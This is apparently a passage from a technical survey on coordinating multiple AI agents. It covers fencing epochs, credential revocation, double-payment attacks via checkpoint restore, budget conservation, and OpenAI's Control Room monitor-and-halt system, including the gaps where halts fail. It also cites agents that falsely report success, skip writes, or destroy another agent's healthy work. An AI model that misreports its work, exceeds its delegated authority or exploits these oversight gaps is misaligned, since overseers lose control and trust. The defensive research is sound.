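A deadlock occurs when two agents each wait for a lock the other holds. Agents read widely when they start, so both soon hold read locks on the same things. When each wants to change something the other has read, neither can continue, and the system has to cancel one and undo its work. The study deliberately used tasks that were sure to conflict, so locks and restarts would add less overhead on tasks that seldom overlap.

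Chroma's agents maintain a wiki from records of coding sessions and company data. Its protocol, called Fission, lets an interrupted agent keep what it has already written:

1. An agent locks a page when it first reads it, so that nobody else can read or change the page meanwhile.
2. Each agent's job carries its time of arrival. An agent that needs a locked page waits if the holder's job is older. If the holder's job is newer, it interrupts the holder and takes the page. Agents therefore wait only for older jobs, and no circle of waiting can form.
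3. The interrupted agent gives up its locks at once, but the pages it has changed stay changed.
4. It then starts the job again with the original arrival time. As older jobs finish, it becomes the oldest, and no other agent can interrupt it.

On the second attempt, the agent has to recognise its own earlier work. Escriva quotes an agent that found the section it was about to add, compared the sources listed there, and concluded that it had already made most of the changes. Agents that lost their locks while waiting to read a page often did not need that page, and returned to it on their next attempt in only about 40% of cases.

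Under Fission, part of a job can take effect without the rest. That suits a wiki, where a correct paragraph stays correct if the rest of the job fails, but it would not suit the transfer of 30 units between two stock records. Chroma also relies on agents writing in a sensible order, for instance adding a section before the links that point to it. Escriva says they nearly always do, and gives no figures for the money or time Fission saves.

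### The worker that comes back late

In Parakhin's design the service that grants the lease also stores the document, so it can refuse a late change. Often these are separate systems. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, works through such a case, in which a scheduler hands out tasks and the agents submit their changes to a repository. The scheduler gives each task an epoch and raises it whenever it reassigns the task. If the number starts at 41, the case looks like this:

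1. The scheduler gives task W-311 to worker A, with a lease and epoch 41.
2. A's renewals stop, perhaps because its process has paused or its network has failed.
3. The lease runs out. The scheduler raises the epoch to 42 and gives the task to worker B.
4. A resumes. Nobody has told it that it lost the task, so it finishes the work and submits it with epoch 41.
5. The repository, or a program that guards it, compares 41 with 42 and refuses the change.
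6. B submits its own change with epoch 42, which then goes through the usual tests.

This applies Chubby's fencing token to a task. Jarmak insists that the target must make the check, not only the scheduler, because a failure makes the scheduler's information about which workers are alive unreliable.

An agent that fails can still report success, "fluently and in detail", as Jarmak puts it, whereas a compiler that fails does not. Chubby's designers did not have to consider this problem. In this design, an agent's claim to have finished only makes its work ready for checking. Likewise, B's higher number gives it the right to have its change tested, but the change is not presumed good. The record of each test also names the exact version of the code the change was tested against, because others may have since replaced that version.

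The epoch alone doesn't distinguish two attempts under the same assignment. If a worker fails and tries again, the epoch stays at 41, so Jarmak also gives each attempt its own identifier. Without one, a late answer from the first attempt could overwrite the answer from the second. Kafka numbers its messages to deal with a similar problem. Jarmak thinks a modest group of agents can keep these numbers in one reliable database without a consensus system.

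The case is a worked example based on Chubby's design and does not measure how often agents return late. Its check also does not help in Yang and colleagues' example, where agents A and B are both allowed to make their changes and the only problem is that A read an old file.

A scheduler can check tasks for overlap before it starts them. Jarmak describes a case, for which no logs survive, where six tasks looked independent but four affected the same file and its test, so the scheduler ran the tasks in two waves. Comparing filenames would not have caught the renamed function, because A and B were writing to different files.

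### Can agents merge conflicting work by understanding it?

Meiklejohn, and Yang and colleagues, regard all this as ordinary concurrency control, the management of simultaneous access to shared data. In their view, the renamed function is a stale read and the lost migration is a lost update, both of which database researchers have studied for decades. The remedies would be versions, conflict checks and rules for who may write. Meiklejohn's *Caucus V1* (2026) describes a first attempt to build such rules into the software that runs the agents instead of their prompts.

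The rival view is that capable models can resolve conflicts themselves. Carlini's agents often ran into merge conflicts, but Carlini says Claude was "smart enough to figure that out". Cursor dropped its separate agent for resolving conflicts because it caused more delays than it removed and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

Chroma's experience was worse. An early version of its wiki used Git, so agents had to resolve conflicts when they saved. Escriva lists eight cases in which an agent abandoned its write. Three gave up after repeated conflicts and four because another agent had changed the page. Only one was right to stop, since the page already contained the new information. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." Part of the difference may be that a wiki, unlike a program, has no tests to reveal a bad merge. The projects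 also used different models.

Yang and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on the models. Conflicts increase with the number of agents, however good each one is. If two agents each change five of 1,000 files at random, they will both change the same file about once in 40 jobs. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each job would average nearly five overlaps. Negotiating over each one uses paid model time, and nobody can inspect or debug rules that exist only inside a model. The paper also cites a trial called CAID, in which agents succeeded on 63.3% of tasks when they worked in separate copies and their work was checked as it was merged. Agents that shared one copy succeeded on 55.5%, and a single agent on 57.2%.

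They don't think the old techniques transfer unchanged, however, because locks block other agents for minutes and restarts waste expensive reasoning. Meiklejohn is unsure how much carries over, since agents, unlike database replicas, can invent facts and lose track of what they were doing.

Lyu and colleagues' own method, the last in the table above, combines the two views. In one of their cases, several programs on a cluster of servers run from a faulty image, the package a program starts from. Agent A has to repair them, and agent B has to create a canary, a trial copy of one of these programs that will later receive a little live traffic. Without coordination, A lists the programs to repair before the canary exists, and B copies the faulty image before A repairs the original. Both agents report success, but the canary still has the faulty image. A's final check lists the canary, but A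 leaves it alone because it is not part of the task.

With Lyu and colleagues' method, the software tells agent B as soon as agent A changes the image B has read. B judges that only one canary setting depends on the image and changes that setting 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents worked in turn, 53.1 with locks and 63.7 with restarts.

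The notices work only because the software fixes an order of precedence among the agents at the start. Suppose x and y are both 8, agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. If each agent gets notices of the other's changes and corrects its own, they keep halving the numbers forever. With A first in the order, A sets x to 4 and ignores B's changes. B gets the notice that x is 4, sets y to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if the agents had worked one after the other.

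The model therefore decides only whether a change affects its plan and what to repair. The surrounding software decides the order, tracks what each agent has read, and undoes writes that arrive out of order. Tracking reads requires every action to go through tools that declare what they read and write. Lyu and colleagues cite another system that monitored agents' network traffic instead and missed 74% of their reads.

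The model's judgment is still a weak point. In 5 of 100 trials, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. If a large project had 20 such conflicts and each went wrong independently at that rate, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better.

Some actions, such as emailing a customer or making a payment, cannot be undone. The software refuses an agent's request to take such an action until every agent ahead of it in the order has finished.

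## 2026: Ending an AI agent's delegated authority

Locks and epochs determine which agent may change a file. Many agents also have permission to act elsewhere, for example to pay suppliers, send messages or delete customer records, and they pass parts of these permissions on to other agents. Suppose A is now an agent that a company has authorised to order stock. A has started several sub-agents and given each a credential, which is data that proves to an outside service what its holder may do. A has also left a message in a queue for another agent. Stopping A's program doesn't end the authority it has passed on, because the sub-agents can still use their credentials and the other agent can still act on the message.

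Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next in *Always-On Agents*. They warn that a stored credential can give access long after the user meant it to end. They also found that researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving retained information than on withdrawing it or recovering from errors.

### What an expiry time guarantees

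Many credentials carry an expiry time, which the outside service compares with its own clock. Suppose the issuer gives A a 60-second credential and then loses contact with both A and the service. The issuer can't tell the service to reject A's requests, but it can count on the service to do so after 60 seconds plus an allowance for clock error. The credential is a lease, and because the service, not A, checks whether it has expired, a late request fails even if A stalled before sending it.

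After the company withdraws its permission, A can keep acting until the credential expires. Expiry stops only new requests that use that credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes what can continue after a credential ends. A may have used its credential to get a second one, start a long-running job, or begin a two-step operation whose second step doesn't check the credential again.

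### Counting operations instead of seconds

A 60-second credential can remain usable for up to a minute after the company withdraws permission. This matters little when the holder is a person making one request a second, who can make at most 60 unauthorised requests in that time. An agent that makes 100 requests a second can make 6,000, and one that makes 10,000 a second can make 600,000. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) therefore proposes limiting credentials by number of operations. If a credential is good for 50 operations, the agent has to ask the issuer for a new one after the fiftieth, and the issuer refuses if the company has withdrawn permission. The agent can then make at most 50 unauthorised requests, however fast it works.

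Parakhin compared four methods in 120 simulated runs, made up of three scenarios with ten random seeds for each method. The simulator measures time in ticks, which can stand for any interval. In the scenario with the fastest agent, a single agent makes 100 requests per tick and loses its permission at the start:

| Method | Most requests after withdrawal | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Credential expires after 60 ticks | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
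| Agent checks its permission every 23 ticks | Speed × (message delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Issuer notifies the agent, which takes 5 ticks | Speed × message delay | 500 |
| Credential covers 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

The exact match with the formulas is weak evidence, because the simulator applies the same rules the formulas describe. Nothing in this scenario was random, so all ten seeds gave the same result. The other scenarios show that the cap's advantage depends on how fast the agents act. With ten slow agents in a chain of delegation, a cap of 60 operations let through 32.3 unauthorised requests on average, slightly more than the 29.9 with expiring credentials. In the third scenario the cap let through 16.0 requests and expiry 2,950.8, but the credentials lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so none expired.

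A cap of 50 requests ends a credential sooner than a 60-second limit only if the agent makes more than about 0.8 requests a second. An agent that makes one request a minute could use a capped credential for 50 minutes after losing its permission. A credential could carry both limits and expire at whichever it reaches first.

The cap also reduces how much work the agent can do. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% with a cap of 50 and 10% with a cap of 10, but these figures are the share of operations that need a new check, not the share of time the agent spends waiting. At 100 requests per tick, a cap of 50 lasts half a tick, and Parakhin assumes that a check takes a full tick. An agent that waited for each check would be idle two-thirds of the time. It could ask for the next batch early, but it might then hold almost 100 operations when the company withdrew the agent's permission.

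If the issuer is unreachable, the cap still limits the damage, but it also stops agents that have done nothing wrong. In a ten-minute outage, an agent with 60,000 requests to make at 100 a second would complete at most 50, compared with up to 6,000 under a 60-second credential. Raising the cap would allow more requests during an outage, but it would allow the same number of extra requests after a withdrawal.

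In the simulation, each agent counts its own operations. A compromised agent can't be trusted to count honestly, so the outside service has to do it. If several services accept the same credential, they have to share one count or each enforce a fixed part of the 50-operation limit. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten sub-agents with 50 operations each could make 500 unauthorised requests. Parakhin adds that a compromised agent could choose its 50 operations to do the most harm, and that withdrawing a credential doesn't make an agent forget the records it has already read.

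### Ending a whole tree of permissions

Zhu and Wang consider an agent whose authority has already spread. In their example, adapted here, the company has authorised A and B separately, and both give work to a third agent, C. A reserves goods with a supplier and leaves a message in a queue asking C to complete the purchase. The company then cancels A's task, receives a confirmation, revokes A's credential, and sees A's program end. C still takes the message from the queue and buys the goods. Shutting down everything that A had started or used would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped C's work for B.

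In their design, each grant of authority has an epoch. If A's grant is in epoch 7, the company ends it in these steps:

1. The issuer records that epoch 7 has ended. From then on it creates no new permissions under that epoch. At the same moment it fixes the list of services and messages that it has to account for.
2. Each outside service installs a fence, so that it refuses any new request that relies on epoch 7.
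3. Each service reports what became of the work it already had under epoch 7.
4. A checker matches every message that one service sent to another with exactly one outcome: accepted, refused or expired.
5. The checker combines the reports into one verdict.

Step 4 is there because separate reports can mislead. One service may report an empty queue just before it receives a message, and another may report that it has nothing to send just after sending that message. Both reports are true, but the message can still cause a purchase.

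The outcome depends on the kind of work:

| Work under A's grant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A sub-agent asks for a new permission | The issuer refuses |
| C acts on the queued message after the supplier has installed its fence | The supplier refuses |
| The supplier accepted an order before installing its fence | The order stands, with a receipt |
| C is doing a job that B's grant also covers | The job may continue under B's grant |
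| A job needs both A's and B's grants | The job can't continue |
| A service can't report on its work | Unknown |

A job can move to B's grant only if that grant is current and covers the job by itself. The system must also authorise the job afresh, and the job must not change or have wider effects. Otherwise A's authority could continue under B's name. The third row is needed because the supplier may accept an order after the issuer has ended epoch 7 but before the fence is in place. The design records such orders but does not undo them.

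The checker returns one of three verdicts: A's grant can cause nothing new, it still can cause something new, or the evidence is insufficient. It never treats a service's silence, however long, as proof that the work has ended.

Zhu and Wang tested a program that follows this design on 17 prepared cases. A separate process scheduled an action, confirmed its cancellation and then tried to carry it out anyway. Cancellation alone failed to stop the action in both cases that relied on it, and ending the epoch without a fence failed in the one case that tried it. With a fence, the program refused the late action in both direct tests, after a restart, and when a process was still working from old data. A second, separately written checker agreed on all 17 cases and rejected 44 falsified records. The tests ran locally, with harmless records in place of real purchases, so they cover the logic of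 the design and not any existing service.

For the guarantee to hold, an outside service must refuse old epochs at the point where an action becomes final, and list everything it accepted earlier. A queue must account for every message, and an issuer must track every credential derived from the one it is revoking. The common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other offer only a request to cancel, which doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

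The design also assumes that every new permission passes through the issuer, but some credentials let the holder make a more limited copy without contacting anyone. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, as calling revocation in chains of such copies "largely unsolved".

### When a restored agent pays twice

An agent can also exceed its authority by repeating an action. Services that take payments commonly guard against this with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with each request. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it returns the earlier result without processing the payment again. This works when an ordinary program crashes and resends the same request.

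Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how a reference number can fail to stop a language-model agent from paying twice. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls, and the service's faulty reply crashes the agent. The software restores the agent from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) made before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it writes the request again with a different reference number. The bank treats this as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

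Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, a version of the open model Qwen3 and a simulated bank. A second payment went through in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without a restore. They also tested an approval meant for a single use. In this attack, a dishonest employee gets approval to delete one customer's data, restores the agent to the moment before it used the approval, and has it delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept a list of used approvals, it refused every reuse.

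*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later studied checkpoints in five agent frameworks and found recovery failures in all the main designs. Saving more of the agent's state doesn't solve the problem, because even restoring a copy of the whole machine doesn't change the bank's records.

Zheng and colleagues propose a program, ACRFence, that stands between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the record:

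- If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier answer and doesn't carry out the call.
- If the meaning differs, for instance because the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.
- If the agent is about to reuse a spent credential, it warns the agent.

They have not built ACRFence, and they point out that the comparing model can misjudge a call or be deliberately tricked. The bank would not have to change anything, but every irreversible call would have to pass through ACRFence, whose record must survive the restore. A crash after the bank had paid but before its answer reached the record would still leave the outcome unknown. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a specification for how software should save and resume agents, uses the same kind of remedy but puts it inside the software that runs the agent.

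### One confirmation, one payment

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat an action when its outcome is uncertain. They gave agents based on three model families 282 high-risk actions. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The share was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous answer and 24% after a handover or restart. Every run included such a problem, so the figures don't show how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use.

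Single-use credentials didn't prevent the repeats. The issuer refused a credential that the agent had already used, but issued a new one each time the agent asked again. Xu and colleagues' remedy, CapLease, ties the permission to what the user confirmed. Suppose the user confirms one transfer of $500 to Bob:

1. **Issue.** CapLease stores one record for this action and this confirmation, with the number of times it may happen, here one. If the agent asks again, it gets the same record and no new permission.
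2. **Prepare.** Before anyone contacts the bank, CapLease changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" in a single step, so only one of several competing requests can succeed. It also computes an idempotency key from the record.
3. **Commit.** The bank's receipt carries the same key, and CapLease marks the record "committed".

If the agent crashes between steps 2 and 3, nobody knows whether the bank has paid, so CapLease sends the request again with the same key. If the bank has already paid, it returns the earlier result. Otherwise, it pays now. The model's wording no longer matters, because the key doesn't come from the model. The company can revoke the permission only until step 2.

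The records also make it possible to tell a repeated payment from an intended second one, which requires a new confirmation from the user. Under ACRFence, a user who wanted to pay Bob another $500 after a restore might get the first receipt back.

To recognise a repeated request, CapLease needs rules for each tool that convert equivalent requests to the same form. Xu and colleagues tested such rules on 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs that differed in effect. The rules cut the share of equivalent requests mistaken for new ones from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never treated requests with different effects as equivalent. Someone has to write these rules correctly, whereas ACRFence uses a model to compare requests.

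In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at twelve different points, CapLease never allowed an extra payment as long as the simulated service honoured the key. When the service ignored the key, duplicate payments occurred. CapLease can therefore limit how many times a payment is permitted, but only the bank can ensure that a repeated request has no second effect. An ordinary server that kept the same records did just as well, so the protection comes from keeping a lasting record of each confirmation, whatever form the credential takes.

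### Money that may already be gone

A budget shared among several agents raises the same uncertainty. In Zhu and Wang's *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a user allows two payments in total, and a coordinator lets A and B make one each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the bank's reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator waits, concludes that A is dead, takes back A's right to pay and gives it to B.
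4. B makes a second payment.
5. A's payment goes through late.

The bank has made three payments on a budget of two, although the coordinator never handed out more than two rights at a time.

A new epoch would prevent only some of this. If the coordinator raised the epoch before step 4 and the bank checked it, the bank would refuse a request from A that arrived afterward. But the bank may already have accepted A's request and still be processing it. The new epoch can't cancel that payment or prove that it never happened.

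Zhu and Wang therefore never return money because of a timeout. Before an agent sends a payment, it sets aside the most that the payment could cost, and this amount stays set aside until the bank provides proof of the outcome. Suppose a budget of $500 gives A $300 and B $200, and A sends a payment of at most $120:

| Situation | A can spend | B can spend | Set aside | Spent | Written off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
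| Before the payment | $300 | $200 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A has sent it and received no reply | $180 | $200 | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| The bank proves that it paid $100 | $200 | $200 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| The bank proves that it never accepted the request and never will | $300 | $200 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The bank can't say, and the company gives up waiting | $180 | $200 | $0 | $0 | $120 |

Every row adds up to $500. The proof in the fourth row needs both the new epoch and a search of the bank's records, because without the new epoch A's request could still arrive after the search. In the last row, the $120 stays written off even if a receipt turns up later. Over time, an agent that deals with an unreliable service can lose much of its budget this way without buying anything.

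A and B can each keep spending their own share while they are out of contact, as with O'Neil's divided stock. Zhu and Wang prove that they can't do the same with unassigned money. Suppose $50 is unassigned, the link fails, and the rules require an agent to approve a $50 purchase without asking the other. If only one agent receives a request, it has to approve it. If both receive one, each has the same information as if the other had received none, so both approve and together they spend $100.

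When agent A sends part of its share of the budget to agent B, the money belongs to neither until a single record shows that B has accepted it or A has cancelled the transfer. When two branches of work merge, the agent that receives them has to establish that their balances came from separate parts of the budget before adding them up, since both may be the same $40.

Zhu and Wang checked the design with a model checker, a second search program and two database processes that they crashed at chosen points. The design stayed within its budget in every run, and the checks caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. Zhu and Wang did not test the design with live models or real payment services.

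What the design guarantees depends on the outside service. The full guarantee requires a service that rejects old epochs, recognises repeated requests, can report the outcome of each request and never charges more than the amount set aside. The agents must also have no other way to pay. If a service gives receipts but doesn't recognise repeats, the design still doesn't return money that may have been spent, so more of the budget may be written off. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the company's accounts will add up but may not match what the agent has spent.

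## 2026: Separated agents that judge who is in charge

An issuer, a coordinator or a bank can settle whose authority is still valid, as long as the agents can reach it. If they can't, each agent has to judge for itself. Suppose a company stores its web shop's prices on S and lets one agent at a time change them. A's instructions put it in charge until it hands over. B's instructions tell it to take over if A has been silent for ten minutes. Then the link between them fails. Ten minutes later, each agent has a sound argument from its own context that it is in charge, because A has not handed over and B has not heard from A.

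An ordinary standby would act when its timer ran out. An agent can weigh other evidence, such as a price change that A left half finished in S, but B would find the same half-finished change if A were only slow. Better reasoning doesn't help, because B needs to know whether A can still write, and nothing it has received shows this.

### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have cut the link between two language-model agents that each had grounds to claim authority and then counted how often both acted, though a few come close.

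Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks. A program between sender and receiver dropped, delayed, duplicated or altered messages at a chosen step, without changing the models or tools. The affected message could be a request to act, a result from a tool, or evidence sent to the agent that checks the work or makes the decision. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and the task failed in 80.2% of them. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. When the fault removed part of a message and left the rest readable, that share was 76.2%.

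How the agents were arranged mattered far more than which model they used. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for agents working in a chain and 3.2% for a hierarchy. The flat teams did better mainly because the deciding agent could often get the same evidence by another path. In matched cases, switching to the flat structure turned 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs into successes, while changing the model did so for 0.2% to 4.5%. These figures measure only task success, and the study doesn't report whether two agents both acted on the same authority.

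*Waggle* (2026), a paper on swarms of 32 or 64 agents, tests a case closer to a stale holder. The researchers suspended a tenth of the agents for two rounds, just as new evidence contradicted earlier information. The suspended agents lost every message sent to them and returned with their old commitments, much as A does when it wakes up after B has taken over. The researchers measured the quality of the work and how much out-of-date information persisted, but did not measure competing claims to one right. They caution that the tests don't cover information that is lost permanently.

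*AgentsNet* (2025) includes a test of leader election. After the agents exchange messages, each is asked whether it is the leader, and the team passes only if exactly one says yes. Repeating this with some of the messages blocked would come close to the missing experiment, but the scoring would have to change, because a team now scores zero both when two agents claim to lead, which is dangerous, and when none does, which only causes delay. The test also records only the agents' answers, and split-brain depends on whether two of them act as leader.

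### Agents as voters

A third agent, C, could break the tie between A and B if all three could hold a reliable vote. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to agree on a number. Messages arrived on schedule, and no agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. Even without hostile agents, agreement was unreliable, and it became less reliable as the groups grew. Most failures were timeouts or discussions that never converged.

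A stalled election is safe because it only leaves the group without a leader, but a forgotten vote can produce two leaders. Suppose C votes for A in epoch 7. C's context then fills up, and the software that runs C replaces the older text with a summary that leaves out the vote. B asks for C's vote in epoch 7 and gets it, so A and B have two votes each in a group of three, and both have a majority. Restoring C from a copy saved before the vote would have the same effect.

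Servers in Raft and Paxos write each vote or promise to disk before they send it. An ordinary program can do this for an agent. C's model may choose the candidate, but the program stores the choice before sending it and answers every later request in epoch 7 with the same name. A fixed message format also helps because, as Mieczkowski and colleagues point out, agents exchange ordinary language, which is open to interpretation. For example, "I can cover for A if needed" could be a vote, an offer or a claim to lead.

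Classical theory also covers voters that contradict themselves. With four voters and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least two voters, so if one of them votes for two leaders, the other still prevents a second leader. In general, tolerating f faulty voters requires at least 3f + 1 voters. But *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that groups of prompted agents can fail to agree even well within this limit. The theory guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but prompting a model to agree doesn't make it follow that procedure.

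Naming a leader in the prompt doesn't reliably help either. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) compared coding teams with and without an agent labelled as coordinator. The researchers had predicted that a coordinator would help most when two agents held conflicting rules. With four agents, teams with a coordinator succeeded in 8 of 10 such runs and teams without one in 12 of 20, a difference that chance could easily explain. With eight agents, teams without a coordinator did as well or better. Pairs with conflicting rules and no coordinator failed 37% of their runs, even though they could communicate throughout.

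### Making an agent stop on time

With a lease, A has to stop when its time is up, and B only has to wait until then. The model can't be relied on to keep time, so the program that carries out A's tool calls has to refuse every call after the lease expires, and any earlier call that might not finish before then. If the lease lasts ten minutes and the slowest kind of call takes two, the program has to refuse calls of that kind after the eighth minute.

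Restoring an agent from a saved copy can also make it act on an expired lease. Suppose the software saves A's state two minutes into a ten-minute lease, including a countdown with eight minutes left. A then crashes, and the software restores it 32 minutes after the lease began. The countdown resumes at eight minutes, so A keeps acting under a lease that ended 22 minutes earlier. The simplest remedy is to treat every restore as the end of the lease and make A ask for a new one.

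### Refusing a request whatever the agent believes

A fencing token protects S even if all of this fails, because S compares two numbers and A's view of who is in charge doesn't affect the result.

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested this kind of separation between an agent's beliefs and what takes effect, using a simulated mining settlement where five inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it. A program checks each attempted act against the state of the simulated world, then either records it in a permanent ledger or refuses it with a coded reason. In three runs, a false belief led an inhabitant to keep trying to haul ore that was already at its destination. The program refused all of these attempts, which numbered 813, 835 and 836.

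These inhabitants were rule-based programs, not language models, and could not learn from a refusal. In a later experiment, the researchers told them about a load of ore that had never existed. Inhabitants that accepted the claim made between 837 and 992 futile attempts per run, and the check at the resource again refused them all. Inhabitants set to distrust the source made none. The check kept the record correct, but only the agents' distrust of the source prevented the futile attempts.

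In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the rule-based inhabitants with agents running the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. In one set of three runs, the inhabitants needed something another party held a lease on. The language-model agents were refused 1, 1 and 3 times and gave way, while the rule-based ones tried 42, 41 and 39 times. The researchers don't claim the models stopped because they understood the refusal, since their slower pace might also explain the difference. The researchers also killed the language-model agents partway through their work and restarted them with no memory. The new agents learned their duties from the settlement's records, and the program never accepted the same work twice.

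One could object that the program refused invalid acts only because the researchers wrote it to. Marsden and colleagues reply that databases are also designed to be consistent, and that the open question is whether the design holds under load. The design held here, although no agent was looking for a way around the check.

The result doesn't fully apply to A and B, because the program judged acts mainly by whether they fitted the state of the world. Ore that has already arrived can't be hauled, but a price change from A can still be carried out after B has replaced A, so S must also check the epoch to recognise the change as out of date.

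### When B wrongly decides that A is finished

B can also make the opposite mistake and destroy A's work when A is healthy and entitled to continue. Junru Zhu, Yixin Yang and colleagues (2026) test a safeguard against this in *LeaseGuard: Incumbent-Preserving Admission Control*, which is unrelated to the Raft paper of the same name. In their test cases, B gets a new task that needs a file, lock, network port or computing capacity that A's running task depends on. An agent with broad permissions can often finish the new task by ending A's.

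Their safeguard is a program between the agents and the computer. It records which task holds each resource under a renewable lease, and checks whether that task is still healthy. If it is, B can't do anything destructive to it without a single-use permission for that resource. The program can also limit how much capacity B takes, or suggest an alternative, such as a different port.

The researchers ran 60 invented conflicts with two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B. The model had to pick an operation and its target from a fixed list. These are the combined results:

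| Safeguard | A's healthy task destroyed | B's task completed | B's task completed and A's intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Prompt telling B to preserve existing work | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| List of forbidden operations | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Lock that makes agents take turns at the check | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The lock made no difference because it only set the order of requests, and B's destructive request was still allowed when its turn came. The forbidden list protected A by blocking nearly everything B needed to do. Larger models, which were not tested, might follow the prompt better.

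A healthy A can still lose its work under LeaseGuard if it misses a renewal, because the program then treats the resource as free. Junru Zhu and colleagues suggest checking A's health before acting on an expired lease. That helps only if the check can reach A. The tests didn't cover partitions, because each ran inside a single isolated container. In a partition, the program would get no answer from A and could judge its health no better than B can. A waiting period like Chubby's lock-delay would make wrongful takeovers rarer but couldn't rule them out.

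### A second holder or a second signature

The effect of a partition on A and B also depends on how the company divided authority between them. If each can make a payment alone, both may pay while the link is down. If A can only request payments and B can only approve them, neither can pay. In terms of votes, a payment needs one vote out of two in the first case and both in the second.

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) call the first arrangement authority replication and the second authority separation. They measured which arrangement coding agents create in practice, using a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading stored credentials. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant and 1/3 if it needs two. Its overall score is the average over the list.

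In the mode of OpenAI's Codex that asks the user for approval, the main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its score is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. A sub-agent it starts gets the same score, and the main agent's score doesn't fall. Each sub-agent is therefore another agent with the same power, though the extra participants might make the system look better supervised.

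Adding a reviewer has the opposite effect. In the most permissive mode of Google's Gemini CLI, the main agent scores 0.916. When a second model has to approve its actions, the main agent scores 0.468 and the reviewer 0.450. An agent's title is a poor guide to which kind it is. In OpenCode, another coding agent, a sub-agent meant for exploring code scores 0.896, the same as the main agent.

In the Codex mode where a model replaces the user as reviewer, 279 outcomes need the reviewer's approval, but it can bring about 134 others alone. If a partition separated the reviewer from the main agent, the two could block each other on the 279 outcomes and both act on the 134.

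Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, however careful or independent it is. The scores therefore measure how many participants have to act, not how likely a reviewer is to notice that A is acting on an old appointment.

### Halting an agent

Someone outside the pair can also end the dispute by stopping one of the agents. Cutting the power is harder than with a server, because an agent's model often runs on a provider's machines while its tools run elsewhere. OpenAI instead controls access to the model. The company's *Control Room* describes a central system that covers its research jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

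凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under test or in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

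The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of permissions, which OpenAI is working to shorten.

This resembles fencing more than a power switch, with the model as the protected resource. The agent's program can keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model.

A halt order normally needs a working connection. When GitHub's file servers tried to shut each other down in 2012, some of the commands had to cross the network that had failed. Control Room partly avoids this problem. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the covered jobs until Control Room is back. A job's permission therefore works much like a short lease, and losing contact stops the job even if no order gets through. The drawback is that a fault in Control Room also stops healthy research.

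Refusing by default doesn't protect the earlier steps. If the monitoring system's alert never reaches Control Room, the job keeps its permission. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions that one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that failed to trigger the expected stop.

A halt also doesn't stop requests already sent. An agent that makes 100 requests a second could send 3,500 in 35 seconds, unless its credential also limits the number of operations. A script that the agent started on another machine may keep running, since it doesn't need the model. Limiting what an agent can reach reduces this risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, as its measure for the research stage.

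The same method would work on A and B if both depended on one model provider that checked permissions this way. If A instead runs its own copy of the model at a site cut off by the partition, no halt order can reach it.

### When the agents share no checkpoint

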